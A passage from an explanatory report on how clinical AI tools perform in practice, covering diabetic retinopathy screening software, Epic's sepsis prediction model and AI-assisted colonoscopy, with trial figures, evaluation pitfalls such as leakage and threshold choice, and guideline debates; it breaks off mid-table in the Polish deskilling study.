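Comparing products across separate trials is unreliable because the patients, cameras and definitions of disease differ. According to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, an American team in 2021 ran seven unnamed systems on photographs of 23,724 military veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%.

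Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), did this on a much larger scale and named the products. They ran eight commercial systems on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London from 2021 and 2022. South Asian patients made 39% of the visits, White patients 32% and Black patients 17%. None of the developers had used these images for training or had access to the human grades.

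The London software was intended for a different use from IDx-DR. England's programme relies on up to three human graders per patient. Under the London plan, the software would grade first, human graders would check everything it flagged, and the patients it cleared would get a result without human review. Scotland has used a simpler automatic grader since 2011, according to Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues.

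In the table, "referable" means disease serious enough that an English grader would send the patient for specialist review. The third column adds the 5,622 visits whose photographs the human graders could not grade, which also need review.

| System | Sensitivity for referable disease | Sensitivity with ungradable visits added | People without referable disease flagged | Sensitivity, White patients | Sensitivity, Black patients |
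|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 69.5% | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.8% | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 92.3% | 60.1% | 96.4% | 94.2% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 83.5% | 25.5% | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 83.0% | 44.0% | 91.0% | 83.9% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 19.1% | 87.8% | 85.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 13.5% | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | 24.6% | 87.6% | 80.3% |

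England expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Only Remidio met both standards, and it did so narrowly. Specificity matters less for a first sorting step, though, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a grader's time. NEC's software would have removed 26% of visits from the graders' queue, and MONA's 77%. NEC's setting would be unworkable in a clinic like those in the IDx-DR trial, where every flagged patient is sent to an eye doctor. Six of the eight products have a second setting that raises fewer false alarms but also finds less referable disease.

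The third column adds the ungradable visits. The study counted a system's "can't assess" as a flag, so adding these visits should have done little harm to the results of a system that recognises bad photographs. EyeArt flagged about 96% of the ungradable visits. MONA flagged only about 36%, so it cleared roughly 3,600 visits in which human graders couldn't see enough to judge. The software may have been able to read some of those photographs. But a patient whose cataract hides the retina would normally get a further examination, and an autonomous system that behaved like MONA would send her home with an all-clear.

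Most of the missed disease was early retinopathy with changes near the centre of the retina, a category on which human graders also disagree. The eight systems flagged between 95.8% and 99.5% of proliferative retinopathy cases. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems did as well as or better than the first human grader, who referred 95.8%. This comparison slightly favours the software, because a system's flag could mean any sign of retinopathy. The first grader recorded some retinopathy in 98.4% of these patients, which would also have led to a second look, and five of the eight systems fell below that figure. However, the systems were judged against the final human grade, which was often the first grader's own, and this favours the humans.

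### Results by ethnic group and age

For the most serious disease, each system's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups, and Rudnicka and colleagues found no systematic bias. For small groups, this evidence is better than that from the breast studies, because the investigators chose a study size that would make such comparisons precise.

For referable disease as a whole, results differed more between White and Black patients. DRISTi found 91.0% of cases in White patients and 83.9% in Black patients. It also flagged 54.4% of White patients without referable disease, compared with 37.8% of Black patients, so it seems to have flagged White patients more readily in general. As with some chest X-ray software, adjusting the threshold might narrow the gap. OphtAI's five-point gap is harder to fix, since its false alarms were about equally common in both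 groups. EyeArt found a slightly higher share of cases in Black patients than in White patients, but it gave false alarms to 48.1% of Black patients without referable disease, compared with 35.8% of White patients.

Age made a bigger difference than ethnicity for some products. MONA's sensitivity fell from 90.2% in people under 30 to 76.2% in those aged 75 and over, or 59.1% when ungradable visits were included. Cataracts and small pupils are likely reasons, and human graders also did worse with older patients.

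The investigators invited 25 companies, and these results apply only to the eight that agreed to take part. The makers of IDx-DR and Google's system were among the 17 whose products weren't tested. A company that expects poor results has more reason to decline. Buyers also can't easily use published data to check fairness, because fewer than a fifth of public retinal image datasets record characteristics such as age, sex or ethnicity, according to *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging*.

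### Whether patients reach the eye clinic

Autonomous screening saves sight only if patients who need treatment get it. An immediate result could help, because the clinic can explain the finding while the patient is still there.

An American randomised trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, tested this with 164 people aged 8 to 21. All 81 in the AI group had an eye examination, compared with 22% of the 83 whom staff referred to an eye doctor. The AI examination took place at the diabetes clinic itself, so this large gain in access was nearly automatic. Of the 25 young people with an abnormal AI result, 16 (64%) then saw an eye doctor. The paper compares this with the control group's 22%, but the two groups had different reasons to go, because those with abnormal results had just heard that something looked wrong, while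 the control group had only been advised to have a routine check.

A trial in Rwanda allowed a fairer comparison because every patient in it needed a referral. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that 275 patients learned of their referral either immediately from the AI or later, after human grading. In the immediate group, 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% in the delayed group (p = 0.048). That is about one more patient attending for every eight told immediately.

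*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, a meta-analysis of six studies, found that attendance at referral appointments was 1.89 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). Results varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any one clinic. The gains were largest at clinics that had switched from referring everyone with diabetes to referring only those with signs of disease. Four of the six studies also included efforts to persuade patients to attend. Installing the software alone is therefore unlikely to double attendance.

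A randomised trial in Tanzania also can't separate the effect of an immediate AI result from that of on-the-spot counselling, because its protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, combines them. The trial does track the relevant patients, counting how many with confirmed referable disease reach the eye clinic within eight weeks. Tanzania's health ministry has committed to AI eye screening in several regions, according to LSHTM's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*.

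Attendance does not guarantee treatment, and none of these trials had preserved sight as its main outcome. The Retinal Physician review warns that a programme can find sight-threatening disease faster than local doctors can treat it. England's success came from a system of invitations, grading of photographs by humans, referral and treatment. Within seven years of the screening programme's launch in 2003, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults there.

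### Liability, referral rules and other eye diseases

A radiologist who misses a cancer is responsible for the reading, even if the software missed it too. With an autonomous system, no clinician reads the images, so the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement "innovative but exceptional". It is sensible because the company set the threshold and the family doctor had no way to spot the error.

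A contract that covers the software's result leaves the clinic responsible for other failures. Staff have to choose suitable patients, take the photographs and make sure that referrals happen. For example, the IDx-DR trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. A doctor who relied on a negative result in such a patient would be using the system on someone the trial excluded, and the developer probably should not be responsible for that.

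American guidelines advise immediate evaluation for severe retinopathy or macular oedema, but only closer follow-up for moderate retinopathy. IDx-DR gives the same result for both. About one in five of the trial patients it flagged (47 of 238) had disease that threatened their sight, and the clinic couldn't tell which ones from the output. Unless the clinic has another way to book urgent cases first, those patients wait in the same queue as people who were flagged by mistake.

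An ordinary eye chart could catch some of the cases the software misses. When Rudnicka and colleagues also flagged everyone with clearly reduced vision (6/12 or worse), the lowest sensitivity among the eight systems rose from 83.7% to about 87%, but the smallest share of visits needing a human grader also rose, from 23% to 35%.

A negative result doesn't rule out diseases the system wasn't built to find. In the IDx-DR trial, 11 patients had an enlarged cup in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software gave six of them a negative result. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of those six had glaucoma. The software also gave a negative result to 13 of the 26 patients with possible signs of age-related macular degeneration. The researchers point out that the benefit of screening for these diseases isn't well established, so they did not design the trial to measure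 it.

A camera test for diabetic eye disease alone clearly benefits people who never see an eye doctor. It could leave patients worse off if it replaces their full yearly eye examination, especially if the clinic tells them their eyes are healthy when the software has only failed to detect diabetic eye disease.

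## The Epic sepsis model: one product in different hospitals

A sepsis model recalculates its score for every patient in a hospital day and night, so it can raise many false alarms about the same person, whereas breast and retinal screening software analyzes a patient's images once.

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. About 1.7 million American adults a year go into hospital with it. The main treatments are antibiotics and intravenous fluids. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. But early sepsis is hard to recognise, because fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure have many other causes.

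Epic Systems' sepsis model runs inside the company's patient-record software, which more than half of American hospitals and health systems were using in 2021. Every 15 minutes, the model uses the latest entries in each patient's record, such as pulse, blood tests, diagnoses and medication orders, to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Like a tuberculosis score, this score is not a probability. If it reaches the hospital's threshold, an alert prompts staff to check the patient.

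### Version 1 and the Michigan test

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, after developing it on about 405,000 patient encounters (hospital visits or stays) at three health systems. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements to estimate a risk. By 2021 it had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals.

That year University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of the model, covering about 38,500 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021). At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It raised alerts on 18% of all patients, and 12% of those flagged had sepsis (the PPV).

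Clinicians had already treated many of these patients, so the model's value depended on the others. It flagged 183 patients who did not get antibiotics in time. The 7% that critics often quote is their share of all sepsis cases, including those that doctors treated promptly. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 missed patients still got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who had neither an alert nor prompt treatment. The model flagged roughly 21% of the patients it could have helped. Staff would have had to check about 7,000 flagged patients to reach those 183, or 38 for each one.

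Epic objected to the threshold. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that such a low setting suited a rapid response team, and that ward doctors and nurses needed a higher one. It also said that hospitals must tune the model before using it. In TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, Epic added that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients in real time.

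The objection to the threshold is weak because Michigan's hospital had chosen it for its own alerts, and it was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases already missed, and the AUROC would still have been 0.63.

Epic's statement didn't address how it had defined sepsis, which Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, considered the main reason for the gap. Malcom explains in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits differ. It had also dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and clinicians miss some cases. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Epic later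 switched to the international consensus definition, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022).

### Antibiotic orders as an input

Version 1 also used antibiotic orders to calculate its score, which made it look better than it was. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. The order raises the score, and an alert appears at 2:15. At 3:00, laboratory results show organ damage, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the last two times will record a warning 45 minutes early, although the doctor had already started treatment. This problem is called leakage because the data used to predict the answer already contain information about it.

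Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps to show how severe sepsis is) before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers therefore calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time using fewer of its scores:

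| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before clinicians ordered any of these tests or treatments | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians suspected sepsis, the model did no better than guessing. Leakage explains only part of the drop, because the record also contains less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Between the second and third tests, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so the shortage of early data may account for more than half of the Epic model's decline.

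*Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) found the same timing problem at five hospitals in North Carolina. Of the patients with confirmed sepsis, 85% reached a score of 8 on Epic's model at some point in their stay, but only 20% did so before a clinician ordered antibiotics or a culture. SIRS, a decades-old checklist of signs such as temperature and pulse, was positive before that point in 43%, but it also flagged 58% of the patients without sepsis, while Epic's model flagged 27%.

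Version 1's accuracy also varied widely between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65, but in one of those studies the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals where patients had more cancer, more long-term illnesses and more sepsis. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish in people who are already very ill, and they are also at high risk of it.

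### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 still used version 1.

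Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. All four had retrained the model locally and were using its alerts in patient care. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the score at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
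|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts checked per true case within four hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Sepsis cases excluded because they began too early | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
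| Median lead over clinicians, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The Michigan PPV follows from the other Michigan figures. Of 10,000 encounters, 410 involve sepsis, and at 60% sensitivity the model flags 246 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 9,590, or about 1,630. Of the 1,876 flagged encounters, 13% involve sepsis. At this setting, Michigan's staff would have had about 51 newly flagged patients a day, six or seven of them with sepsis.

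MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's share of sepsis cases and kept its own specificity, its PPV would have been about 50%.

As in tuberculosis screening, hospitals can't safely copy each other's thresholds. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would find fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and possibly far fewer. Retraining the model locally didn't remove the differences between sites.

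Version 2 is clearly better than version 1. Version 1 still ran in the background at all four health systems, so Wong and colleagues could compare both versions on the same patients. Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14% across the systems, and version 2 performed better at every one. This comparison is fairer than comparing version 2 with the AUROC of 0.63 reported in 2021, because the 2021 study covered only admitted patients, while the new one also included emergency visits.

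Including emergency visits makes the prediction task easier, because most people who go home the same day are nowhere near having sepsis. In Dutta and colleagues' study of version 2 at nine Massachusetts hospitals, the AUROC was 0.89 across all 198,494 encounters, two-thirds of which were emergency visits without admission. It was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Half of all encounters at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, so short visits probably explain part of their high AUROCs.

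### Counting patients or counting alerts

Most of these figures are calculated per patient. If a patient's score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis begins, that counts as one correct warning. But staff see the alerts one at a time, and have to decide each time whether the patient needs attention now.

Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold 30 hours before sepsis begins and stays above it. The model produces 120 scores in that time. If researchers evaluate the model once per patient, it has made one correct prediction. If they check whether sepsis followed each score within four hours, the last 16 scores are correct and the other 104 are false alarms.

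Wong and colleagues calculated that, when each score was judged separately, staff would have to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within four hours. The range was 21 to 35 with a 12-hour limit, and 4 to 8 when sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. A hospital where a nurse must go to the bedside immediately after an alert needs the four-hour figure, while one where a team keeps a watchlist can use the whole-stay figure.

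*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger difference in 31,951 encounters at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, there were six false alarms for each true one when counted per patient, and 24 per prediction.

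Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual per-patient method is biased in the model's favour. For patients with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, which is usually short and so leaves little time for a false alarm. Their own, lower figure is an average of accuracy calculated separately for each hour after admission, so the model gains nothing from giving higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common. They also used the version without local retraining. Dutta and colleagues got a per-prediction AUROC of 0.84 with a retrained model and an eight-hour limit.

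Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for some hours so that staff receive fewer of them. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm often silenced the alert that would have come just before sepsis began. This result probably makes muting look worse than it is, because a nurse who has responded to the first alert may still be watching the patient when sepsis develops. But muting can't make an alert more accurate, and the PPV at the four health systems remained low even with muting.

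### Early cases and the lead over clinicians

Version 2's scores are unreliable in the first hour of care if the patient hasn't yet had a blood count. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored those scores and excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour. The exclusion removed between a tenth and almost a third of all sepsis cases.

If those cases count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% in Oregon and 54% at Emory. The patients probably came to less harm than one would expect from these figures, since many were visibly ill on arrival and doctors were already examining them. Still, a hospital that expects the model to catch 60% of its sepsis cases will find that it catches fewer, and the size of the shortfall depends partly on how fast the hospital's laboratory runs blood counts.

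When version 2 correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so before clinicians suspected sepsis. Wong and colleagues dated clinical suspicion from the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and the median lead time ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. When they counted only scores from before clinical suspicion, the AUROC fell by at most 0.03. By this measure, version 2 largely avoids the failure that Kamran and colleagues found in version 1.

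Because the alerts were live, though, the study may overstate the model's lead over doctors. If an alert appears at noon and prompts a doctor to order a lactate test at 1:00, the study records the model as an hour ahead. The alert may well have helped, but nobody knows when the doctor would have acted without it. Wong and colleagues also warn that alerts can lead to more cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so an alert can help create the case it is counted as predicting. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the switch to version 2, which suggests this effect was small. But the hospitals had already been using version 1's alerts, which could have raised the rates before the switch.

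### Three definitions of sepsis

No laboratory test settles whether a patient had sepsis, so researchers apply rules to the patient's record. Dutta and colleagues scored the same encounters under three sets of rules, with no clinicians seeing the model's output:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
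| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The number of cases varies by a factor of about 2.5 depending on the definition of sepsis, although the patients and the model are the same. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, but Sepsis-3, which Epic used to develop version 2, gives the highest PPV because it includes more cases. A company could truthfully advertise any of the three AUROCs, and a buyer who compares two products tested under different definitions learns very little.

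Changing the definition didn't fully answer Singh's objection to version 1 either. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if clinicians ordered a culture and antibiotics. This misses patients whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated, the very patients an alert is supposed to find. If the model flagged them, the study would count those alerts as false alarms.

The same rule affects the tests for leakage. In the Massachusetts study, ignoring scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference to the Sepsis-3 result, which is expected because the researchers had dated the onset from the first culture or antibiotics. Ignoring scores from after the first lactate order was a tougher test and lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of version 2's accuracy there may therefore depend on what doctors already suspect.

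### Results by age, sex and race

Wong and colleagues compared AUROCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity at each site. They found that the model's performance closely followed how common sepsis was in each group. But groups with similar AUROCs can have different shares of missed cases, as in the chest X-ray studies.

In the Boston study, the model's sensitivity at a threshold of 25 varied with age. Among patients under 34, it found only 35% of sepsis cases, despite an AUROC of 0.87. Among those over 69, it found 67%, but it also flagged about a third of the patients without sepsis. The younger group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the model's true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%, still well below the figure for older patients.

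Sensitivity differed little by race. It was 63% for White patients, 60% for Black patients and 59% for Asian patients, with fewer than 100 cases in each of the last two groups. As with biased X-ray labels, these comparisons leave out any cases that doctors failed to suspect, and such cases may be more common in some groups than in others.

### Testing the model locally

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run Epic's models silently first, as the Massachusetts and Boston hospitals did, and to budget for continued monitoring. An editorial published with the 2021 study said health systems need to employ data scientists who can do this work. Many hospitals had switched on version 1 without testing it locally. This was easy because the model came with the record system and, as the Michigan researchers noted, federal regulation was loose.

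Small hospitals will struggle to follow this advice. The two smallest hospitals in the Massachusetts study together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. If a model found 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 69%. Such hospitals could pool their data with similar ones. Even without pooling, they can count their own alerts within a few days.

### Whether the alerts reduce deaths

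Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, concludes that AI sepsis tools most consistently improve steps in care, such as how soon patients receive antibiotics. A few studies also link the tools to fewer deaths.

Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*) that septic patients in MetroHealth's emergency department got antibiotics almost an hour faster with the model and lived longer. The claim probably refers to a randomised project that Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues published in 2022. That project sent the alerts to both clinicians and pharmacists in an emergency department, so a ward that installs the software without involving a pharmacist may not get the same benefit.

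An Epic spokesperson, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, cited studies of version 1 in which the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower and patients got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Faster antibiotics can't explain a drop that large. If each hour's delay raises deaths by 4%, saving 40 minutes should lower them by about 3%. Staff may have improved care in other ways at the same time, or the alerts may have changed who was diagnosed with sepsis. If 15 of 100 diagnosed patients die, the death rate is 15%. If alerts lead doctors to diagnose 20 more people with mild illness, all of whom survive, the rate falls to 12.5% even though the same number of patients die.

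A trial that compares deaths among all patients, whether or not doctors diagnose sepsis, would avoid that problem, but it would have to be very large. About 10% of the sepsis patients at the four health systems died in hospital. Even if alerts brought every patient's treatment forward by an hour, a trial would need roughly 200,000 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting the expected reduction in deaths, compared with the 7,401 that Wong and colleagues had.

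## Colonoscopy: detection with AI and doctors' skill without it

During a colonoscopy, AI software and the endoscopist look for the same growths at the same time. The endoscopist, usually a doctor but sometimes a nurse, passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back. The main targets are adenomas, polyps that are harmless at first but can turn into cancer. The endoscopist can usually remove them during the procedure, so colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as find it.

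Ordinary colonoscopy missed 35% of adenomas and AI-assisted colonoscopy missed 16% in six studies cited by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*. Clinics can't count missed adenomas in routine practice, so they rely on the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The measure is crude because finding one of a patient's five adenomas counts the same as finding all five.

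GI Genius, a system sold by the American company Medtronic, connects to existing colonoscopy equipment and marks anything that looks abnormal with a green box on the live video, according to the ISRCTN registration of a British trial. The endoscopist then examines the marked tissue and decides whether to remove it. NICE's *New AI tools could help save lives* compares such software to an extra pair of eyes, but the software can only mark what the camera shows, so a polyp behind a fold goes unmarked until the endoscopist moves the camera to bring it into view.

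### More adenomas, mostly tiny

The British trial, COLO-DETECT, randomly assigned 2,032 adults at 12 NHS hospitals to colonoscopy with or without GI Genius. Seager, Sharp and colleagues (2024), in *Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius*, report an adenoma detection rate of 56.6% with AI and 48.4% without, a difference of 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 12.7). The average number of adenomas detected per colonoscopy was 1.56 with AI and 1.21 without. Independent reviewers attributed no adverse events to the software. Medtronic paid for the trial, and the endoscopists knew when the software was on.

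Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found a larger gain among 795 patients at four Danish centres. The detection rate was 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without it. Each centre switched the software on for two weeks and off for two weeks instead of randomising individual patients. In the AI group, 22% of patients had come for a check after earlier polyps, compared with 14% in the other group, and such patients tend to have more adenomas. This difference might account for about two of the 12.5 points. But the gain was 16 points among patients from the screening programme, who aren't affected by this imbalance, so most of the overall gain is probably real.

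The extra adenomas in Denmark were nearly all very small:

| Size of adenoma | Found with AI (399 patients) | Found without AI (395 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 mm | 413 | 323 |
| 6–9 mm | 63 | 54 |
| 10 mm or more | 63 | 61 |

The number of large adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancerous, barely changed. The endoscopists also removed more polyps that weren't adenomas, 233 compared with 184. Lagström and colleagues conclude that unnecessary removals didn't increase, but their measure leaves out every patient who also had an adenoma. However, 22 of the 49 extra polyps were sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer.

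Across 44 randomised trials, the average detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. The share of patients found to have an advanced lesion, the kind that matters most, rose only from 11.5% to 12.7% with AI.

Some later trials found no overall gain. In one with 1,399 participants, summarised in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, the detection rate was 54.7% with AI and 53.9% without, although endoscopists using AI found serrated lesions in more patients (9.0% against 6.0%). Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested 1,356 people in Taiwan and found a significant gain only among those with a positive stool test, again from tiny adenomas (*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*). AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports that a German-led trial found no improvement in people with Lynch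 syndrome, an inherited condition that raises bowel cancer risk.

The usual explanation is that the endoscopists in these trials already found most of what there was to find. That can't fully explain the results, because AI still greatly increased detection in the Danish screening patients, whose detection rate was 58.1% without it. Fatigue may also matter. In Montreal, the detection rate with AI was 49.9% in an endoscopist's first three colonoscopies of the day and 39.9% in later ones, while the rate without AI stayed at about 40% all day, according to *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*. Endoscopists may stop paying attention to the boxes, as hospital staff do with sepsis alerts.

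### Whether finding more polyps prevents cancer

No randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to the 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. Guideline panels therefore relied on a computer model that followed 100,000 simulated people in their sixties for ten years:

| Per 10,000 people over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
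|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopy | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

By the best estimates, 58 more people need follow-up for each cancer avoided. The extra follow-up is close to certain, but there may be no reduction in cancer.

The model also makes the doubtful assumption that the known link between an endoscopist's detection rate and patients' later cancers still holds when software raises the rate. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection*, argue that a high detection rate probably reflects thorough inspection of the bowel. A thorough endoscopist also finds the dangerous lesions that others overlook. Software could raise the rate by marking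 more tiny polyps already in view, without making the inspection more thorough, and the benefit would then be smaller than the model predicts.

In 2025 three panels reviewed essentially this evidence and reached different positions. The BMJ's guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), weakly recommended against routine use of AI. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy weakly recommended AI for screening and follow-up, by 13 votes to six. The *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025), from the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA), made no recommendation.

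The BMJ and European panels disagreed mainly about what patients would want. The BMJ panel thought most well-informed patients would rather avoid extra colonoscopies and worry than gain a small, uncertain benefit, and the European panel thought the opposite. Both were guessing, because neither had relevant studies of patients' preferences. The BMJ panel included three patients, whereas the European society chose its members for their expertise in colonoscopy, which may have influenced the outcome. The gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique said in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* that the American draft had favoured AI until a public consultation.

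AGA planned to update its guideline within one to two years. In England, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) allows the NHS to use six products, provided it collects the missing evidence. The draft named five, and NICE added the sixth, CADDIE, after receiving cost data, according to its *Consultation comments and responses*. NICE also lists an ongoing study of cancer rates after colonoscopy with Olympus's ENDO-AID system.

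### The Polish study

All these estimates assume that endoscopists working without the software are as good as they were before it arrived. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption at four Polish centres that had introduced ENDO-AID in late 2021 for a randomised trial. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done on "off" days in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, when staff were still getting used to it.

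The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average. Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. If the cause was deskilling, a loss of unaided ability after working with AI, it happened to very experienced doctors within about three months.

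The size of the drop varied a lot between centres. The figures for the later period follow from the published totals:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI arrived, software off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
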